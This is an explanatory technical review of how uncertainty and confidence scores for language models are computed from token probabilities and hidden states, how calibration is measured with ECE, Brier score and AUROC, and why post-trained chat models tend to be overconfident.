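# Calibration and Cost of Uncertainty Estimates Drawn from a Language Model's Token Likelihoods, Embeddings and Activations

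## What does a white-box uncertainty score measure, and when is it calibrated?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so readers can't easily tell them apart. An uncertainty score is a number for an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong, while a confidence score should be lower. Researchers compute these scores from the model's internal quantities, from the disagreement among several answers to the same question, or from a confidence estimate that the model generates.

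A system with a good score can abstain from answering, route the question to a person or flag a statement as probably false. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) describe flagging an output as a suspected hallucination (plausible text that is false or unsupported) when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Routing is useful mainly because of the volume of answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) point out that companies produce far more answers than their staff can check, and that a random sample will miss most of the bad ones. A score lets reviewers start with the doubtful cases.

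### From question to answer

Before a language model processes a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position with information from the tokens before it. The vector that a layer holds at a given token is a hidden state, and the numbers in it are activations. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) examined five small models with between 24 and 36 layers each.

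After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary held only "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits of 5, 4 and 1, the probabilities would be 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A decoding rule then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The system appends that token to the text and runs the model again, until a special token ends the answer.

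In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe generation as two steps. The input and the weights fix the token distributions, and the decoding procedure maps them to an output. If decoding draws tokens at random, the same model can answer the same question with "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next. An ordinary image classifier gives one distribution over a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model gives a new distribution at every token and has no fixed list of possible answers. This process doesn't require the model to compute the probability that its finished answer is right, so every uncertainty score is a proxy for that probability.

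Token likelihoods are the probabilities that the model's final step, the softmax, assigns to the tokens in the answer. Software usually reports their logarithms, or logprobs. Activations come from earlier in the process, at a layer and token that the researcher has to choose carefully. Ghosh and colleagues wanted the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything. An early version of their software kept recording after generation began, so the recorded activations included information about the answer.

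Embeddings are vectors that represent a whole text. A developer can build them from the language model's hidden states or by running the finished answer through a separate encoder. The second method needs only the text, so a score that uses embeddings may require no access to the language model.

### What each signal requires

Anyone who runs the model can get its logprobs, as can users of an API that returns them. Getting hidden states generally requires the weights and a machine to run them on, which in practice means using an open-weight model or one's own.

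Authors disagree about whether token probabilities count as white-box access. Kang and colleagues call them grey-box and keep "white-box" for hidden states, attention weights and parameters. *GENUINE* (2025) draws the same line, and DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* also puts embeddings in the grey category. Ou and colleagues, Bouchard and Chauhan, and *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) treat token probabilities as white-box.

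The labels can mislead even within one scheme. A method known as P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true and takes the probability of the token "True" as the score. Kang and colleagues list it as black-box, although it needs a token probability, while Ou and colleagues list it as white-box. The wide sense is safer for questions of cost and access. In that sense, a white-box method needs logprobs, hidden states or weights, and a black-box method needs only the model's text output.

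### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a confidence score is calibrated, 80 percent of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be right. Calibration describes the group as a whole and doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

No test set holds enough answers at exactly 0.8137 to check the condition there, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. Perfect calibration puts the points on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts them below it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number:

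ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 with a confidence of 0.9 and 50 with a confidence of 0.6. In the first bin 35 answers are right, an accuracy of 0.7, and in the second 25 are right, an accuracy of 0.5. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are therefore 0.2 and 0.1. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

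The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It requires no bins, and a lower score is better. For these 100 answers it is 0.255.

Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance. The example has 60 right and 40 wrong answers, which form 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 875 pairs, and the two are tied in 1,150, so the AUROC is (875 + 575) / 2,400, or 0.604.

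Four ways of scoring the same 100 answers show how far the measures can come apart:

| Confidence for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.604 |
| 0.45 and 0.30 (every score halved) | 0.225 | 0.281 | 0.604 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 (the true accuracies) | 0 | 0.230 | 0.604 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.500 |

Halving every score turns overconfidence into underconfidence and makes calibration worse, but AUROC doesn't change because the order stays the same. Setting the scores to the true accuracies makes calibration perfect, but the ranking is still mediocre.

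Measured results also show that a score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Ou and colleagues ran 16 methods with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Perplexity, which is computed from the average logprob of the answer's tokens, was among the better methods at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.71, but its ECE was 0.74. Eccentricity, which measures the spread among sampled answers, had the lowest ECE of the 16, at 0.41, but its AUROC was 0.37, worse than random ranking.

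Whether a score must be calibrated or only rank answers well depends on its use. A team that can check 5 percent of its answers by hand needs only a good ranking. Deciding when to abstain usually requires calibration too. In one test, Ghosh and colleagues gave a model one point for a right answer, deducted two for a wrong one and gave nothing for a pass. Under those rules, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above two thirds. If a score ranks answers well but runs 0.2 too high, applying that cutoff to it will lead the model to answer when it should pass.

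### Scores that are not probabilities

Many raw white-box scores are neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, because they are not probabilities that can be compared with an error rate. One common score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that this score is zero when every token has probability 1 and grows without limit as the probabilities fall. The entropy of a distribution over k outcomes ranges from 0 to the logarithm of k. Other methods use the distance between a hidden state and the average of many others, or the determinant of a matrix built from hidden states, and the scale of those numbers depends on the model's vectors. AUROC can be computed directly from any of these scores, but ECE requires mapping them to the range from 0 to 1 first.

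The mapping matters more than the single line papers usually give it would suggest. Kang and colleagues use the word "calibration" for several such mappings, including min-max normalisation, which sets the lowest score in a sample to 0 and the highest to 1. This puts the scores in the right range but doesn't tie them to errors. Bouchard and Chauhan divide an entropy by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1, which gives a confidence score but not a probability of being right. Only recalibration, which fits the mapping on answers already marked right or wrong, aims to produce that probability. An ECE for an entropy or a distance therefore depends on both the signal and the mapping. This applies to the 0.74 for perplexity, because raw perplexity is never below 1 and has to be mapped before it can be treated as a probability.

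### Calibrated on what?

Calibration is defined over a distribution of questions and correct answers, so a model can stop being calibrated when that distribution changes, even if its weights and scores stay the same.

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that Jev, a commercial classifier whose maker, TypeSafe, advertises calibrated probabilities, can't be calibrated for every customer. Two companies may define spam identically but receive different mail, and Jev returns the same probability for the same message at both. If Jev gives 0.7 to messages with an invoice attached, and 70 percent of those are spam at the first company but 30 percent at the second, the score is calibrated for the first and badly overconfident for the second. Only a model that gave the true probability for each individual message would stay calibrated however the mix of messages changed. Molas concludes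 that users should treat Jev's outputs as scores rather than probabilities until they have recalibrated them on their own data.

A model's calibration can vary with the language of the data, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it names the data. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested two open-weight models, LLaMA-3 and Aya, on translated versions of a multiple-choice exam. Both were much better calibrated in English than in other languages, where expected calibration error (ECE) was around 23 percent for LLaMA-3 and 27 to 28 percent for Aya with ten or more bins.

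### Where ECE goes wrong

ECE depends on how the confidences are binned. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed it for one set of confidences under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156. Binning matters more when a model uses only a few confidence values. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly stated 90, 95 or 100, and moving from 10 bins to 20 changed its ECE by up to about 13 percent of its value. Shifts of this size seldom reverse a large difference between methods. In the five-rule comparison, the original confidences did worse than both recalibrated versions under every rule. But such shifts can reverse a gap of 0.01, and some papers rank methods by gaps that small.

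Bins can also hide errors entirely. If half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.88, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.82, both averages are 0.85 and the measured error is zero. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, explain why no estimator fully solves this. Accuracy could in principle change sharply between neighbouring confidence values, so without assuming some smoothness, every estimator will be far off in some cases, however large the test set.

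Their own measure does not use bins. It sorts answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies neighbouring differences and averages the products. The products average to zero where the model is calibrated. Where it is overconfident, neighbouring differences both tend to be negative, which makes their product positive.

ECE's more serious weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that a score can have an ECE of 0 without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, a score of 0.6 for every answer does this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists this weakness among the main reasons to distrust ECE. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that on easy benchmarks, even a poorly chosen constant can have a low ECE. For example,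 if a model is right 95 percent of the time, a score of 0.99 for every answer has an ECE of only 0.04.

Ghosh and colleagues found something close to this in practice. They compared verbalised confidence (the level a model states in its output) with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, of which the models got 28 percent right. Verbalised confidence had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070. After recalibration it clustered near the overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 0.5. Sampling agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well and had the lower Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. A constant guess at the overall accuracy would have scored 0.202. A probe on hidden states fell between the two methods on both measures, with an ECE of 0.050 and a Brier score of 0.152. All of the models were small, with at most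 7 billion parameters, but ECE and Brier score can rank methods in opposite orders at any model size.

The Brier score reveals the problem because it equals calibration error, minus the spread of accuracy across confidence levels, plus a term for how mixed the outcomes are overall. For the original scores in the table, this is 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.255. The last term can also make the Brier score misleading, since it shrinks when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, LLaMA-3's ECE was worst on Chinese, yet its Brier score there was almost its best outside English. It is sensible to report ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and accuracy together.

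### Uncertain about what?

A high uncertainty score can have more than one cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as with a clear question about an obscure fact, and more training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which has no single answer until someone names the sport. DNV's guide uses a question about what to do with a pig stuck in a pipe, where "pig" could mean the animal or, in the oil and gas industry, a pipeline inspection gauge.

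In theory, total entropy is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the average entropy that would remain if the right weights were known, and the epistemic part measures how much plausible sets of weights disagree. Calculating the epistemic part requires several sets of weights. A deployed language model has one, so the token distribution from a single run mixes both kinds of uncertainty.

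Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured the effect of the mixing. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 scoring methods on five models using the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves as the system discards its most uncertain answers. A ratio of 0 matches random discarding, and 1 matches a perfect ranking. The probability of the whole answer scored 0.580 on the single-answer questions, 0.417 on those with several acceptable answers, and 0.438 on a mix of single-answer and vague ones. All 16 methods did worse in the last two cases than on the single-answer questions alone.

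If a question such as "name an animal that lives in the desert" has N equally good answers and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, the score rises to log N although every answer is right. Vague questions instead lower the score, because the models almost never asked for clarification. They answered under one reading, with high token probabilities and consistent samples. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer should abstain or look it up, whereas a model given a vague question should ask the user to clarify.

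The experiment covered short factual questions and left out reasoning models, so the size of the drop may differ for other questions and models. Theory does support the direction of the drop. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a formal proof that scores from sampled answers or from several models are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Most benchmarks for these scores use questions with one right answer, which makes the scores look better than they would on ambiguous questions.

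## How is uncertainty computed from token likelihoods, and why does it differ from the chance of being right?

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the chance that the model would write exactly that string when sampling from its own distributions. There are several reasons this score differs from the chance that the string is true. Some make the score too low, and others make it too high.

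### Five scores from one list of probabilities

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with "The capital is Sydney." and assigns its five tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.99. Let p_t be the probability of token t given the question and the tokens before it, and let T be the number of tokens.

| Score | Formula | Value here | Meant to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
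| Sequence probability | p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T | 0.33 | Doubt anywhere in the answer, added up |
| Length-normalised probability | (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T)^(1/T) | 0.80 | Typical doubt per token, whatever the length |
| Perplexity | 1 / length-normalised probability | 1.25 | The same, as an effective number of choices per token |
| Mean token entropy | average over t of −Σ p_t(v) log p_t(v), summed over every vocabulary token v | needs the full distributions | Hesitation among alternatives, including tokens the model did not pick |
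| Minimum token probability | smallest p_t | 0.40 | One weak spot, such as a wrong name or date |

Software usually works with logarithms, because the product of several hundred probabilities is too small for a computer to store accurately. The negative log-likelihood of the answer is the sum of −log p_t over its tokens, here 1.10. Dividing that sum by T and taking the exponential gives the perplexity, which is the reciprocal of the length-normalised probability. The two therefore always rank answers identically from most to least confident and have the same AUROC. Only the length-normalised probability lies between 0 and 1, which Bouchard and Chauhan list as an advantage.

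Unlike the other four scores, entropy depends on how probability is divided among the alternatives to a token. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.40, the entropy at that position is 0.67 when "Canberra" has the remaining 0.60, and 3.13 when sixty other tokens have 0.01 each.

### Many wordings, one answer

"Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are three strings that give the same answer. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the answer has a probability of 0.9, but the most likely string has a probability of only 0.4. Holtzman, West and colleagues named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so each acceptable wording reduces the probability left for the others.

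Competition between wordings can even change which answer ranks first. Suppose three wordings of "Canberra" have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and "Sydney" has a single wording with 0.40. The right answer, "Canberra", has a total probability of 0.60, but the most probable string is "Sydney".

Having many possible wordings for an answer makes its score too low, and because the number of wordings varies by question, the ranking of scores is distorted too. A reason can be worded in hundreds of ways, far more than a year can. A low sequence probability can therefore mean that the model lacks the fact, or only that there are many ways to put it. For multiple-choice tasks, Holtzman and colleagues divide each option's probability by the probability of the same words after a neutral prompt, so that an option isn't scored lower merely because its wording is rare. For free-form answers, which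 have no list of options, semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of sampled strings that share a meaning.

### Length

Sequence probability shrinks with every token. If each token has probability 0.95, a 20-token answer scores 0.36 and a 100-token answer scores 0.006, although per-token confidence is the same. The length-normalised score is 0.95 for both.

Length normalisation can hide a single unlikely token that matters. Take a 100-token answer in which 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one, a surname, has 0.05. Its length-normalised probability is 0.96, higher than that of an answer in which every token has a probability of 0.95. The minimum token probability would reveal the doubtful surname, but it also tends to fall with length, since a longer text has more places where the model could have chosen a different token.

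Experiments haven't settled whether the negative log-likelihood of the whole answer or its per-token average ranks answers better. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, tested both on five open-weight models and three sets of short factual questions. The whole-answer score did better in 12 of the 15 combinations, with a mean AUROC of 0.715 against 0.646. One possible reason is that long answers to short factual questions are often rambling, so length is a warning sign, and averaging removes it. Ou and colleagues found that on TriviaQA the two scores differed by at most 0.035 on all four models that returned token probabilities, and each did better on some of them.

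### Tokens that carry no claim

In "The capital is Sydney.", only "Sydney" can make the sentence factually wrong. It has a probability of 0.40, but the other four tokens are grammatical and have probabilities close to 1, which raises the average to 0.80. A token's probability can also be low for reasons unrelated to the facts. A model may split its probability between "The" and "Australia's" as the first word of a sentence, which doesn't indicate whether it will name the right capital.

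Code is a hard case, because most of its tokens follow from syntax and a single wrong operator can break the program. The thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* warns that code that doesn't do its job can still pass an uncertainty check if its tokens have high probabilities. The results of Ou and colleagues on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, are consistent with this. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.64 on one model and 0.55, 0.52 and 0.44 on the other three. With errors of ±0.04 to 0.05, the last three can't be distinguished from guessing.

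### Likely text and true text

A language model first learns to predict what people have written. If a popular falsehood appears more often than its correction, even a model that had learned its data perfectly would give the falsehood the higher probability. All five scores would indicate low uncertainty for an often-repeated claim such as "People use ten percent of their brains", and fresh samples would repeat it. Reweighting the token probabilities can't fix this, because they contain nothing that separates a common belief from a true one. Later training changes the model's objective, which also affects the probabilities.

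Likelihood scores are better at detecting errors that come from a lack of knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a question about which country has the longest coastline. Gemma-7B ranked "Russia" first with a probability of 0.147 and the right answer, "Canada", just behind it with 0.136. The low probability of "Russia" signalled that the answer might be wrong.

### Chance in the question

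For some prompts, a low token probability is correct. A model asked to flip a fair coin should give "heads" a probability of 0.5, so an uncertainty score that treats 0.5 as a sign of doubt would flag a valid reply.

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model ten prompts of this kind, including a coin, a die, a deck of cards and a roulette wheel. They drew five replies per prompt, then repeated the test with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. Every reply was a valid outcome, but the probabilities were far from the theoretical ones. Both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability of about 1.0. For the die, both always answered "4", and GPT-4.1 gave that reply a probability of 0.96 instead of one sixth. Adding "fair" lowered GPT-4.1's probability only to 0.92 and raised DeepSeek's from 0.30 to 0.59, further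 from the correct value.

A token probability of 1.0 is therefore badly wrong as the chance of the coin landing that way, though it happens to be right as the chance that the reply is acceptable. A model that represented chance more accurately would look less confident. Ten prompts are a small test, and few users ask a chatbot to roll dice, but the same conflict arises whenever the correct answer is a distribution, for instance when a system simulates customers or picks a random sample.

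### Twenty-one methods compared

How much this matters in practice depends on the model and the task, and a comparison that Ou and colleagues published in June 2026 covers an unusual number of both. They tested 21 scoring methods on five models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were TriviaQA's trivia questions, GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and HumanEval. They used 16 of the methods when the models answered directly, and added five designed for reasoning chains when the models wrote out their reasoning first. They reached DeepSeek-V3 through its API and tested it only on direct answers, with seven methods that need no token probabilities.

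The evaluation used seven metrics. Three measure ranking: AUROC, the area under the precision–recall curve, and the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Three measure calibration: ECE, the gap in the worst bin, and the Brier score. The seventh, labelled coverage, is the area under a curve of errors against the share of answers kept. In the published figures it equals 1 minus the rejection metric, so only six of the metrics are distinct.

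Likelihood scores did very well in one setting, Qwen3-4B answering TriviaQA questions directly. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.85, mean token entropy 0.83 and perplexity 0.82, while no method that compares several sampled answers exceeded 0.76. The order was reversed with the Llama models, where sequence probability had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.60 and the best sampling methods had 0.81 and 0.84. How well likelihood scores rank answers therefore depends on the model.

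The calibration figures are harder to interpret. For Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA, answering directly, perplexity and sequence probability were almost level on AUROC, at 0.628 and 0.618. Their ECEs were 0.642 and 0.290. Sequence probability appears to be much the better calibrated of the two, but the pattern across other models and tasks suggests otherwise:

| Model and task | Sequence probability: AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Perplexity: AUROC | ECE |
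|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K, direct | 0.621 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.613 | 0.748 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TriviaQA, direct | 0.618 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.628 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA, direct | 0.597 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.606 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, with reasoning | 0.664 | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.601 | 0.057 |

The ECE and Brier score of sequence probability are nearly identical in every row, which happens when all the confidences are close to 0, because both measures then equal the model's accuracy. The answers were probably long enough to push their sequence probabilities close to 0. In the first row, the model was right about 4 percent of the time, so near-zero confidence gave a small calibration error. In the last row, it was right about 83 percent of the time, and near-zero confidence was off by 0.82. Perplexity's mapped values, by contrast, seem to have been high, which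 suits an accurate model but badly overstates the accuracy of a weak one.

If this is right, the 0.290 and the 0.642 mostly measure how far the model's accuracy was from each end of the scale. Scoring every answer 0 would have matched sequence probability's ECE in all four rows.

Ou and colleagues don't say how they mapped perplexity to the range from 0 to 1. The results for another of their scores, MaxTokProb, hint that they transformed the raw values. MaxTokProb is apparently the highest token probability in the answer, which should be close to 1 for almost any text. Yet in six combinations of model, task and setting, its Brier score is exactly 0.25 with no variation, which is only possible if every answer received a confidence of 0.5. These ECEs would be much easier to judge with the mapping formula, the accuracy and the average confidence alongside them.

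The same problem affects the overall ranking, which Ou and colleagues based on each method's average over all seven metrics. Deg and EigV, two methods that measure agreement among sampled answers, came first in both settings. Sequence probability came next when the models answered directly, but fell ten places when they reasoned first. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning chains vary more in length and style, which adds noise to token-level scores. This may explain part of the drop, but the AUROC of sequence probability rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task when reasoning was added. Reasoning also made the models far more accurate at mathematics, which raises the ECE of a score that stays near 0.

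### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

If grammar dilutes the signal, an obvious repair is to count some tokens more than others. Four methods do this in different ways.

Shifting attention to relevance (SAR), a method from Duan and colleagues, deletes each token in turn and uses a separate similarity model to measure how much the meaning of the text changes. The size of the change becomes the token's weight, and the score is the weighted sum of the negative logprobs. If "Sydney" got a weight of 0.78 in the example and the other four tokens shared the remaining 0.22, the normalised probability of the answer would fall from 0.80 to about 0.48. A fuller version also gives more weight to sampled answers that resemble the other samples.

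MARS, by Bakman and colleagues, replaces the equal weight of 1/T in the length-normalised probability with a weight that reflects how much each token contributes to the answer's meaning. Words that answer the question therefore get more weight than words that repeat it.

LARS, from an overlapping group of researchers, replaces the hand-designed formula with a small trained model. The model takes the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities as input, and learns from answers already marked right or wrong to predict whether an answer is right. It can in principle learn that certain tokens or patterns of probability are misleading. This approach requires a set of labelled answers, and the result may not carry over to questions unlike those in the set.

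Claim-conditioned probability, by Fadeeva and colleagues, accounts for differences in wording as well as grammar. At each position, a second model, trained to judge whether one statement implies or contradicts another, sorts the other tokens the model might have written into those that keep the claim the same, those that contradict it, and those that change the subject. The score for the position is the probability of the first group divided by the combined probability of the first two, so synonyms and changes of subject don't lower it. Multiplying these scores over the words of a claim gives a score for that claim alone, which is useful when a long answer contains one wrong date. Toney-Wails and Wails report that Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, checked it against human annotation, and found results comparable to fact-checking with outside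 sources.

There is little independent evidence of a gain. Of the four, Ou and colleagues ran only MARS in its original form. On TriviaQA with direct answers, its AUROC differed from that of plain perplexity by +0.7, +0.3, −0.2 and −2.2 points on the four models. This may be a poor test, because short answers have little grammar to discount. On GSM8K with written reasoning, which has plenty of grammar, MARS was ahead by 2.1, 3.8 and 4.0 points on three models and behind by 0.6 on the fourth. This pattern is what one would expect if discounting grammar helps, but the figures have errors of two to three points each.

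A method that applies SAR's weighting to reasoning chains did worse, trailing plain perplexity on TriviaQA by 10 to 16 points on all four models. Ou and colleagues suspect that methods of this type depend heavily on response format and implementation details, so the result doesn't show that SAR works poorly on ordinary answers. Nguyen and colleagues, who propose a rival method, call token weighting's performance moderate.

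Of the four, only LARS addresses popular falsehoods, and only partly, because its labels add outside information about the truth.

### The case for probabilities alone

Nguyen and colleagues take the opposite line. They argue that the extra models which judge meaning are an unnecessary expense, and that the probabilities of a few whole answers are enough. Their method, PRO, starts from predictive entropy, the entropy of the model's distribution over all possible answers. Nobody can compute this exactly, since the number of possible strings is astronomical. But the probabilities of the K most likely strings, p_1 down to p_K, set a floor under it:

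PRO = −log p_K − Σ p_i log(p_i / p_K), with the sum running from i = 1 to K.

No string outside the top K can have a probability above p_K, so each unit of the remaining probability adds at least −log p_K to the entropy. Adding that minimum to the exact contribution of the top K strings gives the formula. If the top two strings have probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, PRO with K = 2 is 1.04. With K = 1, it reduces to the negative log-likelihood of the most probable string, which is 0.69 in this case.

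In practice the method generates ten answers by beam search, which looks for high-probability strings, and drops any whose probability falls below a threshold. One answer may remain if the model concentrates its probability there, or several if it spreads the probability among them.

PRO had a mean AUROC of 0.739 across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best score on 11 of them. The best single string had a mean of 0.715, and the strongest meaning-based method 0.709. PRO also stayed ahead when Nguyen and colleagues varied how closely an answer had to match the reference to count as right, but they ran that check on only one model and one dataset.

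About two thirds of the average gain over the single string comes from two of the 15 combinations, both with Llama2-13B. On TriviaQA, for example, that model's AUROC rose from 0.684 to 0.802, and most of the rise came from considering a second string. In the other 13 combinations, the average gain was about 0.01. PRO also had an advantage over its competitors, because Nguyen and colleagues tuned its threshold on 100 labelled questions for each combination but ran the other methods with the settings recommended in each method's own paper. The best thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.90, so a user without labels would have to rely on the suggested default of 0.4.

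The proof assumes that the K strings are all different, but one worked example, about the sixth president of the United States, lists "John Quincy Adams" three times with a probability of 0.455 each, which adds up to more than 1. The published score is 0.404, while counting the name once gives 1.36, so the repetition made a right answer look much more certain. Some of PRO's success may therefore come from accidentally counting how often the search returns the same answer.

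The experiment used models that were already old when the paper appeared, tested only short factual answers, and measured only AUROC. Its results are reasonable evidence that the probability of the best string is a strong baseline for ranking short answers, and that including a second or third string sometimes helps a lot. Like other entropies, PRO would still need recalibration before anyone could read it as a chance of being right.

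## Why are chat and reasoning models' token probabilities less calibrated than base models'?

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat or reasoning model through post-training, which usually rewards the model for good replies. Base models' token probabilities are often close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training tends to make them overconfident. The most likely cause is the change in training objective. Text prediction penalises inaccurate probabilities, while most reward schemes depend only on the model's output.

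### The first measurements

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt labeled the possible answers with letters, and the probability of each letter served as the model's confidence in that answer. This kept probability from being split among different wordings of the same answer. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a varied collection of tasks, and on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. ECE fell as the models grew and when the prompt included worked examples. It was computed over ten bins with equal numbers of answers, using only each question's most likely option. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse.

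OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, again using the probabilities of the letters A to D as confidence. The ECE is 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. These figures aren't directly comparable with an ECE for chosen answers alone, because the bins cover all four options of every question, including those with very little probability.

Kadavath and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in a brief test of models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people are likely to prefer. The models' calibration looked very poor, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely corrected it on three sets of questions.

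### Why log loss favours accurate probabilities

In next-token training, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the training data contains many questions that the model can't distinguish, and the answer is A for 70 percent of them and B for the rest. If the model gives A a probability of q and B a probability of 1 − q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is smallest when q is 0.7, the true share. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

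A language model writes whole answers rather than single letters, so the argument needs an extra step. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) supply it in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is right only 60 percent of the time when it gives its most likely answer a probability of 70 percent, lowering that probability in all such cases would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss.

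The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that training on huge amounts of text makes every easy improvement. The improvement is easy only if the model can tell, before its first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a long calculation.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler test, which compares how often real text and the model's own text exceed a probability threshold. If the two rates differ, multiplying the probability of every string above the threshold by a suitable factor would lower the loss, so training should remove the difference. Equal rates are a much weaker condition than a low ECE because they concern only one threshold.

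Kalai and colleagues also prove that even a calibrated base model must get some arbitrary facts wrong. Its error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear just once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

### Why rewards favour certainty

Suppose the model from the example receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it picks A with probability q, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This increases with q, so the model maximizes its average reward by always picking A (q = 1).

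| Probability of A | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.70 |

Raising the probability of A from 0.7 to 1 increases the share of right answers from 58 to 70 percent, although the model has learned nothing new about the questions. This helps users, but the probability no longer reflects that A is wrong 30 percent of the time.

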